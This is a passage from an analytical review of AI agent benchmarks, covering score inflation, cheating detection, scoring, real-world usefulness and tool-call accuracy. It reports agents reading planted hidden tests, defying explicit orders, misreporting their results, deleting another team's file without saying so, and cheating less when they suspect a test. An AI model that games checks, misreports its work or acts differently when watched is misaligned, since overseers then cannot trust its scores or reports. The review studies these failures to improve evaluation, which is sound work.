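A developer can raise a score even if the agent never cheats and has never seen the tasks. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Its score averages 50 percent, but a single run will often be five points higher or lower. If the developer runs the benchmark five times and publishes the best run, the published score will average about 56 percent. If the developer then excludes ten of the failed tasks as broken, the score rises to 62 percent, or 56 passes out of 90 tasks.

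Removing broken tasks is good practice when the choice of tasks doesn't depend on which ones the agent failed. Princeton HAL, for instance, excluded its flawed airline tasks based on published faults. But a developer who investigates only failures can inflate the score, because broken tasks that the agent happened to pass still count.

Evaluation settings are harder to judge. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast episode on benchmark cheating, links to launch posts with quite different setups. The setups for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included parallel selection, in which the agent makes several attempts and software picks one to submit. If the software picks without access to the hidden tests and customers can buy the same setup, the score fairly describes a more expensive product, but it isn't comparable with a rival's single attempt. If the software uses the hidden tests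 to pick, the figure is pass@k and should be labelled as such.

Developers also decide which benchmarks to report. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's score of 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not disclose what the tasks were or how it had checked them, and gave no results for other companies' models. The answers to a private benchmark are less likely to leak, but nobody outside the company can check it for the other problems.

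### How evaluators detect cheating

The most direct way to detect cheating is to give the agent an opportunity to cheat and record whether it takes it. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder with the reference solution and the hidden tests to the 89 tasks of a revised Terminal-Bench, as if left there by mistake. A monitor records every time the agent opens or changes one of the planted files, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. They tested five models under five prompts, ranging from the unmodified task to an explicit order not to read the folder.

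Agents opened or changed the files in 16.4 percent of the 2,183 completed runs, but the rate depended heavily on the prompt. Across the five models, the reported rate was 36 percent with no warning, 26 percent with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and 4 percent with the explicit order. The general warning is the most realistic of these conditions, since a designer who knew about a weakness would normally fix it.

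Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, because the monitor misses any cheating that doesn't touch the planted files. The rates could also overstate cheating, because the monitor records access, and an agent that opened the solution might still have done most of the work itself.

Traps catch only the shortcuts that their designer thought of. To catch others, evaluators look for signs of cheating in the result or the transcript. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on programming problems: extra tests that the agent never sees, a check for edits to the test files, and an LLM judge. The judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear cases, and the extra tests improved detection very little.

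Longer runs are harder to judge. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searches for suspicious commands and queries, sent its findings back to the judge, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. Asking the agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

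Meta's HackBench benchmark measures how well models can locate cheating in very long records. According to a Chinese news report, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), it has 169 trajectories from agents doing AI research, 41 with natural cheating and 128 into which the researchers inserted it. The median trajectory has more than a million characters and just one cheating command, and the average number of commands is 264. The model under test must name the cheating commands. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses a prompt for the same task, with instructions to list all the cheating commands and nothing else.

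Claude Opus 5 had the highest F1 score, 64.88 out of 100, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.47. The other models stayed below 53. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged commands that really were cheating) with recall (the share of cheating commands that the model flagged). A monitor that flagged two commands in every run, one of them the only real cheat, would have a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 67. A score in that range is usable for directing a human reviewer to the right part of a log. But every run in HackBench contains cheating, so the score doesn't measure false alarms on honest runs.

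False alarms may be the larger problem in practice. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 percent of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The high catch rate conflicts less with the HackBench result than it seems to, because deciding that a run contains cheating is easier than finding the command used to cheat.

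When cheating is rare, even an accurate auditor can flag more honest runs than cheating ones. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 runs contain cheating, and an auditor catches 98 percent of them but wrongly flags 3 percent of the honest runs. It flags 1,960 cheating runs and 2,940 honest ones. If the benchmark automatically fails every flagged run, 60 percent of the runs it fails this way will be honest.

### Rates in current models

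The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on 25 ordinary tasks, across 20 models. The table combines its figures with others that Faisal reports from the same test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
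| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the 95 percent range for Claude Opus 5.5 may run from about 1 to 8 percent. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tricking a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

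Cheating rates on these everyday tasks are falling from one generation to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. All the Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash, though part of that gap might be because Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line.

There is less reason to think that cheating rates are falling on hard tasks with weak graders. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports several tests of Claude Fable 5.2, run over a few days in November 2026, with results that peralice calls very tentative. On a set of tasks with planted temptations, the model cheated about 10 percent of the time, versus about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose grader had real flaws, after peralice raised the target so that the model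 could not easily reach it. Roth and colleagues likewise found more cheating on harder tasks.

Some of the decline may also come from models recognizing the tests. In one task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate dropped to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured cheating rate will understate how often it cheats in real use.

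A model's cheating rate depends on the benchmark, so a claim that it "rarely cheats" needs to name the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models from their study on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by writing special cases for them, the models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2 percent. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted folder and least often on ImpossibleBench.

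### Scoring a run that contains cheating

When evaluators find cheating in a run, they can let the pass stand, count the run as a failure, or drop it from the calculation. Counting it as a failure changes nothing if the run had already failed. *Tmax* (2026), which describes a small terminal agent, reports two clear cases of reward hacking, both of which had scored 0 anyway.

The choice matters a great deal on Cybench. The percentages below are calculated from Kouremetis and colleagues' published counts. The first three columns cover the same runs, in which the agents were not told to avoid cheating. The last column covers a second set of runs, in which the prompt told the agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution elsewhere.

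| Model | Cheated passes count | Cheated runs fail | Cheated runs dropped | Honest passes when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 35% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 65% | 83% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 9% | 20% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 39% | 45% | 52% |
| All models | 42% | 26% | 39% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tie if cheated passes count. GPT-5.5 leads by 30 points if cheated runs count as failures, and Opus 4.8 leads by 17 if the evaluator excludes them. Each model attempted 23 tasks once, so a single task is worth more than four points, but chance doesn't explain these changes in the lead because all three comparisons use the same runs.

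Dropping the runs in which an agent cheated is the least reliable option. Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 of the 23 puzzles and solved the other eight, so it scores 100 percent when the 15 are dropped. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, dropping those runs leaves an easier test for the agents that cheat most.

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting honest passes as a share of all tasks, which they call the solve rate. Cheating then earns no credit, but the solve rate can understate what an agent can do, because an agent that takes a shortcut never shows whether it could have solved the task without one. GPT-5.4 solved two puzzles honestly in the first set and nine in the second. Where the budget allows, it is better to close the shortcut and run the task again, and to publish the pass rate and the solve rate together until then.

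### When a "hack" is a reasonable solution

Some of what evaluators record as cheating may be a sensible response to a badly written task. Kouremetis and colleagues gave their agents web search and, in the first set of runs, did not forbid them from using it to find solutions. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent under test had taken action in the real world. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute said that the models had not been told to avoid the internet.

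The planted folder is open to the same objection. Roth and colleagues put a notice in it to mark it off limits to agents, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. Many employers would be satisfied with what Claude Opus 5 did in one run without a warning. It read the hidden tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them.

Definitions usually depend on what the task's author intended, so they don't settle such cases. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for systems that detect reward hacking, has the detector estimate how likely the user is to want the behavior flagged. This is reasonable, but two careful judges could give different estimates.

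Better instructions would have prevented some of this behavior, but in the following cases the agent had been warned, recognized that its solution was improper or gave a false account of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted folder more often after a general warning (60 percent of runs) than without one (48 percent), and still used it in 16 percent of runs after an explicit order not to read it. GLM-5.2, under the same order, reasoned that the rule banned reading the files but perhaps not running them. The terminal agent in *Tmax* described its solution as cheating and submitted it anyway. Peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers used in its code.

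Whether such a pass should count depends on what the score is used for, as it does when an agent skips a required check. A company that lets its programmers search the web can reasonably count finding and applying an existing fix as a success. But a flag copied from a published walkthrough doesn't show whether the agent can discover unknown security flaws, even if no rule forbade looking it up.

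## Whether completion rates predict useful work

Even without grading errors or cheating, a completion rate measures only how often an agent met a benchmark's conditions. A company that buys the agent wants to know how much of the agent's work people can use. Whether the completion rate predicts this is a question of what Cronbach and Meehl call predictive validity, with usable work as the criterion.

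The most direct way to test whether completion rates predict useful work is to have the benchmark's grader and the people who would use the output judge the same work. Comparing benchmark scores with a company's productivity is easier, but a weak correlation could come from the grader, from differences between the test tasks and the company's own, or from employees who use the agent badly. When the output is the same, only the standard of judgment changes. The users should not know whether an agent or a person did the work, and they should judge some human work too, because they would also reject some of that. They also need to judge some output that the grader failed, to find out whether the benchmark rejected usable work.

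This design can show whether an agent that passes 60 percent of tasks produces usable work 60 percent of the time, and whether the agent with the higher pass rate produces more usable work. The second result matters most to a buyer choosing between two agents.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR applied this design to SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge into its main code. METR had four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches written by agents based on five models, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and it did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

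The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is useless. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. This adjustment reduced the average gap between test scores and the lower merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24. After the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

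Dividing by 0.68 applies the earlier correction formula for grader errors to the maintainers, assuming a false-fail rate of 0.32 and a false-pass rate of zero. If maintainers sometimes accept a bad patch, the agents' true rate is lower than METR's figure. But the maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human baseline and made the agents look worse.

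Some of the rejected patches had passed the tests even though they didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of these style problems. The agents also had only one try, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. The study therefore measures how often a patch is usable as delivered, which is a stricter standard than being useful after revision.

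METR also expressed both sets of verdicts as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model has an estimated 50 percent chance of succeeding at.

| Model | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
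| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but the order of the three middle models is reversed between them. The estimates are rough because the tasks don't vary much in length, so the reversal is only a hint that the tests misrank models. It fits METR's observation that GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

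There is little evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was barely significant. It fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the study is weak evidence about the size of the gap for current models.

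### Whole pieces of paid work

Other evaluators have people judge complete jobs instead of using an automatic grader. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to the research group Epoch AI, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

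The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index launched. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports higher scores for three newer models: 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects. Part of the rise may come from the test setup. The newer agents worked in stronger scaffolds, with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out.

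The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an LLM judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge's acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3 percent. On newer models the judge was far too lenient, accepting 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the human rates. The automation rate rose about sixfold from the older models to Opus 4.8 by the judge's measure, but only two and a half times by the human one. Yet the judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

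One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why the judge's estimate was too high. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the model in the right program, and current agents are still weak at operating such software. OpenAI has a similar problem with GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. Its automated grader agrees with industry experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

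Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected all of their work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

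In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the employee standard. These results somewhat understate what agents already do at Epoch, because Epoch removes a task once agents can handle it. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

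### Records of agents at work

A company can also measure success on the work it gives its agents, so the tasks are sure to be realistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) does this for the company's own researchers. Its estimates cover work that agents finished without human help.

| Tasks handed to agents | Period | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
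| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

The increase since March may not come entirely from better agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If a team first gave its agents only serving code and later switched two-fifths of the work to monitoring, the rates in the last two rows imply that its overall success rate would rise from 25 to about 47 percent with no change in the agents. A benchmark avoids this problem because every agent gets the same tasks.

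Company records also depend on what the company counts. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's previous report, from September, left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

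Measures of activity, such as how long agents run, predict useful work even less well than completion rates do. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, but researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

An agent's logs may establish little on their own. In *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, Bosch (2026) audited twelve weeks of records from one coding-agent deployment, including 41,495 transcript files. One log, a "claims ledger", had 28,055 rows. An automatic retrieval routine had produced 27,938 of them, and the other 117 were a mix of entries that didn't show that anyone had completed a task or got a correct result.

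The durations were also a misleading measure of independent work. Of the transcript files, 87 spanned more than eight hours, but only 41 did after Bosch subtracted the longest pause from each. An anomaly detector had flagged 65 percent of the turns it scored, but nobody had independently labeled those turns, so the true failure rate could be much lower or higher. Other deployments may keep better records, but to count completed tasks, a company has to link each attempt to an outcome that somebody checked, such as a merged patch or a refund on the right card.

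### Where the link breaks

Task descriptions leave out much of what makes work usable. A maintainer expects a patch to follow the project's style, and a designer at Epoch knows that a chart should make one point clearly. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics. A benchmark that checks only the written requirements can't detect this kind of failure.

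In some ways, benchmark tasks are easier than real ones because somebody has already defined the problem. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could take over a whole profession. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask colleagues for missing files and notice when a request makes no sense.

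Benchmark tasks made from real work can also be unfairly hard. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it noted that the bug reports and patches came from long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. An agent that is given the first message and graded with tests written for the final patch may fail because it doesn't know what people decided in between. Its score would then understate how useful it would be to someone who could answer its questions.

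Completion rates also leave out the time people spend writing requests and checking results. Let *h* be the hours a person needs to do a task alone, *r* the hours spent on the request and the review, and *p* the chance that the result is usable. If the person has to redo unusable work from scratch, delegating takes *r* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours on average, so it saves time only if *r* < *ph*. For a three-hour task and an agent whose work is usable 60 percent of the time, *r* must be less than 1 hour and 48 minutes. If 60 percent is instead the benchmark pass rate and users accept only half of the work that passes, *p* is 0.3 and *r* must be less than 54 minutes. The formula assumes that a failed attempt has no value and that the reviewer catches every failure. An agent with a lower pass rate can save more time than one with a higher rate if its mistakes are easier to see.

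Valuable work can still take considerable effort to review. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

In a controlled experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 20 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools, although the best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. The slowdown finding is out of date, and METR has had trouble replacing it. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider the data from their follow-up unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers may be the ones who gain most from the tools, so the follow-up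 probably understates the speedup.

Finally, an agent's score on one kind of work may not predict how well it does on another. Agents do worse on coding tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Agents can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. An agent that reliably completes two-hour programming tasks may therefore fail at most two-hour jobs in another field.

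### The case that benchmark gains are real

Still, there is good evidence that newer, higher-scoring models are also more useful. The best comes from a randomized pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot measured participants' active working time, including time spent checking the model's work, and a faster script is useful in itself. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's automation rate is nearly four times that of Opus 4.6. Both results favor Fable 5, but by different amounts, and the pilot involved only one task, with an outcome that is easy to measure.

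Rankings on benchmarks and on real work also agree on the top two models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, ahead of all other models. The same two led when Epoch tested six models on its own work. If the index were unrelated to performance on that work, its top two models would take the top two places by chance one time in 15.

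A third piece of evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, agents that score well are doing work valuable enough to speed up a leading laboratory. This evidence is partly circular, because the acceleration is itself measured in benchmark scores. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

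There is much less evidence of real gains on work that requires judgment. METR's November update included tasks of this kind (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training may explain the difference, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the result. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can check, so completion rates mostly cover the kind of work on which agents are improving fastest.

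## Tool-call accuracy and its link to achieving the goal

Unlike a completion rate, which measures an attempt as a whole, tool-call accuracy measures individual steps, so it can show developers where an attempt went wrong. But whether a call counts as correct depends on what the grader compares it with, and few of the possible comparisons involve the user's goal.

### Ways to score a call

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading agent whose user asks it to buy 150 shares of a company at the market price. The agent should look up the price (457.23) and then call an order tool with four arguments: "Buy", the stock's symbol, the price and the number of shares. In one example of a wrong call, the agent writes "Sell" instead of "Buy".

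The most lenient check, on format, requires only that the call name an existing tool and supply arguments of the right type. The mistaken order passes because "Sell" is a legitimate value. It also passes a check on tool selection, because the agent used the order tool. It fails only when the grader compares the argument values with the correct ones. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines tool selection accuracy as the share of steps with the right tool, and argument correctness as the share of calls whose arguments are all valid and correct. These formulas count every mistake equally. If a developer gives credit per argument instead, the sale scores 75 percent, the same as a purchase at a slightly outdated price.

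A grader can check a tool call's arguments without running the call. It parses the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which separates the function's name from the names and values of its arguments, and compares this tree with that of a reference call. Differences in spacing don't affect the result, and the method works even if the tool is private or expensive to run.

Matching on execution results requires a working tool, because the harness runs the call and compares the result with the expected one. Two differently written calls with the same effect therefore both pass. A much weaker version counts every call that returns no error, but even that depends on accurate responses from the tool. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a tool's response may be missing, late or inconsistent with the system's actual state. If a payment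 tool times out after paying, the log shows a failed call, and an agent that tries again will pay twice.

The strictest method compares all the agent's calls with a reference sequence. This detects missing and extra calls, but it also rejects any other valid sequence.

### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) combines several of these methods. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls (another name for tool calls). The current version, V4, was announced on July 17, 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's documentation. The evaluation package on Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* page was released on March 23, 2026.

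BFCL began with single requests, which it graded by matching parsed structure. Its second version added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, and the third added conversations in which the user makes several requests. The fourth added web search, memory and tests of sensitivity to format. EvalScope is a separate tool that runs the benchmark, and its documentation, *BFCL-v4*, gives the weights of the five parts and an example run with qwen-plus.

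| Part | What it tests | Weight | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | web search and memory | 40% | 35.8 |
| Multi-turn | several requests in one conversation, some with a missing function or parameter | 30% | 37.5 |
| Live | single requests with functions that users contributed | 10% | 85.0 |
| Non-live | single requests with functions that experts selected | 10% | 85.0 |
| Hallucination | making no call when no function fits | 10% | 95.0 |
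| Overall | | 100% | 52.1 |

The example used only ten tasks per category, so it illustrates the arithmetic but isn't a fair measurement of the model. The model did well on single requests, but they count for only a fifth of the overall score. With equal weights it would have scored 67.7. An overall BFCL score is therefore not the share of calls a model gets right, and a buyer who wants that figure has to look at the component scores. BFCL also counts any category a developer didn't run as zero in the summary scores, so a partial run can make a good model look poor.

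For multi-turn tasks, BFCL simulates the systems that the tools act on, executes the calls and checks the resulting state at the end of each turn. Agarwal and colleagues note that this gives credit to an agent that corrects a failed call within the turn.

Both kinds of check make mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues compared BFCL's checker with their own on 2,351 single-turn tasks, using the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat. Theirs accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's accepted, which raised the score from 84.1 to 86.7 percent. BFCL's checker can reject a call because a list is in a different order, a timestamp has another format, or the model left out an argument whose default value was already right. The difference was far larger on benchmarks that BFCL's checker wasn't designed for. On one of them, xLAM-60K, the same outputs scored 17 percent with BFCL's checker and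 82 percent with the other. A company that uses BFCL's checker on its own tools could therefore conclude that a capable model performs poorly. The newer checker can also be wrong, since it accepts some phrases only because a language model represents them as similar.

State checks can fail more often. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts reviewed 200 attempts by MiniMax-M2.7 on BFCL V4 and disagreed with 40 of the verdicts. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 failures were mismatches between the final state and the expected one. Some occurred because the agent omitted a required action. Others resulted from differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request, or from the harness ending the attempt before the agent could correct itself. The researchers offer a competing benchmark, so they have an interest in finding such faults, but the reported causes are specific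 enough for others to check.

### Correct calls, wrong outcomes

The agent that refunded the wrong booking made a well-formed call to the right tool but gave the wrong booking number. Checking the call's arguments against a reference catches this error if the reference includes the booking number. Calls that the agent should have made but didn't are much harder to detect.

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the user wants a folder with three subfolders and the matching emails moved into them. One successful agent needed ten calls: four to create the folders, three to search for emails and three to move them. An agent that stopped after creating the folders would score 100 percent on the calls it made but only 40 percent on the calls the task required. Suppose another agent made all ten calls and then deleted the user's sent mail. Ten of its eleven calls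 would be right, so it would score 91 percent on the calls it made, which is lower than the agent that stopped early. It would still score 100 percent on the calls required, and neither percentage would reflect the harm of deleting the mail.

Formulas that divide by the number of calls made also leave out tasks in which the agent makes no calls. On EmailBench, GPT-5 failed 71 of 206 tasks without calling any tool. Those tasks had no effect on the share of its calls that ran without an observed error, which was 92.1 percent.

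BFCL tests for unnecessary calls by giving the model a request that none of the available functions can fulfill. The model passes if it makes no call, so a model that never called anything would get full marks on this part, although it would fail most of the others. BFCL also tests whether the model makes a call when it should, but leaves that test out of the final score.

A forbidden call is a different problem, because it can happen even when the right tool exists and works. An airline agent with a cancellation tool still has to refuse a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow, and sometimes it should ask the customer a question before calling any tool. An extra lookup usually wastes only time and money, but an extra payment or deletion may be impossible to undo, so it makes sense to count unwanted changes separately rather than average them with harmless lookups.

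Calls that a grader marks as incorrect can also help achieve the goal. If the reference sequence finds a booking by its number and the agent finds it through the customer's profile, strict matching marks the agent's call as wrong even though it retrieved the right information. Even an invalid call can help, because the error message may show the agent how to use the tool. Graders that check only the final state don't penalize these departures from the reference sequence, but they have the same limitations as other state checks.

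### How errors compound

Most tasks need several calls, so a small error rate per call can become a large one per task. If a task needs n calls and each is independently right with probability p, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. At 95 percent accuracy per call, that chance is about 60 percent for ten calls and 36 percent for 20. To get all ten calls right 90 percent of the time, an agent needs about 99 percent accuracy per call.

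This calculation leaves out the agent's ability to correct its mistakes. If it notices and repairs 60 percent of them, only 2 percent of its calls stay wrong, and the chance of success over ten calls rises to 82 percent. The calculation also treats every call as necessary. If four of the ten are optional lookups, only six have to be right, and the chance of success is 74 percent even without repairs.

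The assumption of independence makes a larger difference. An agent that needs ten correct calls per attempt and gets 95 percent of its calls right on average can complete anywhere from 50 to 95 percent of its attempts, depending on how its mistakes cluster. The completion rate is 95 percent if the mistakes are concentrated in 5 percent of attempts, where every call is wrong. It is 50 percent if no attempt contains more than one mistake, because half of the attempts then contain one.

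One mistake often causes others, because an agent that opens the wrong booking will probably go on to change it. The way an evaluator measures call accuracy therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an agent gets 95 percent of calls right as long as all its earlier calls were right, but gets every call wrong after its first mistake. It completes 60 percent of ten-call tasks, although only 76 percent of its logged calls are correct. An evaluator who assumed that errors were independent and raised 76 percent to the tenth power would predict a completion rate below 7 percent.

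*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured tool-call accuracy on chains of up to eight calls. At each step, the model chooses a tool according to whether its current number is odd or even and passes the number to that tool, which returns a new number for the next step. On six-call tasks, llama-3.1-8b-instant got 57 percent of calls right when the experimenters supplied a correct history, but only 18 percent when it had to continue from its own results. For allam-2-7b, the figures were 47.5 and 15 percent.

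The experiment used small open models, and the size of the effect doesn't carry over to the best agents. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the five models with usable results, made no mistakes in 298 calls, so it had no errors that could spread. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it can't show how often errors spread in current commercial agents.

### Why a fixed reference hides recovery

Noorain and colleagues set out to measure how often the models recovered from a mistake, but found that their scoring method made this impossible. The reference for each task was a fixed list of calls containing particular numbers, and each tool calculated its output from constants that the model couldn't see. Once a model chose the wrong tool, it got a number that wasn't in the reference and couldn't work out the number the next call needed to match the reference. Every later call was therefore scored as wrong,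 however sensibly the model continued.

Models that departed from the reference never returned to it in the 580 cases where they had another call to make. Chance would have produced about 0.006 returns. The result isn't evidence that the models can't recover, because a model that corrected a fifth of its mistakes would have scored zero, just like one that corrected none. The researchers still fitted a statistical model, which estimated the damage a mistake did to later calls at 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for another. The scoring rule had fixed the true value at exactly 1, but the usual diagnostics showed no problem.

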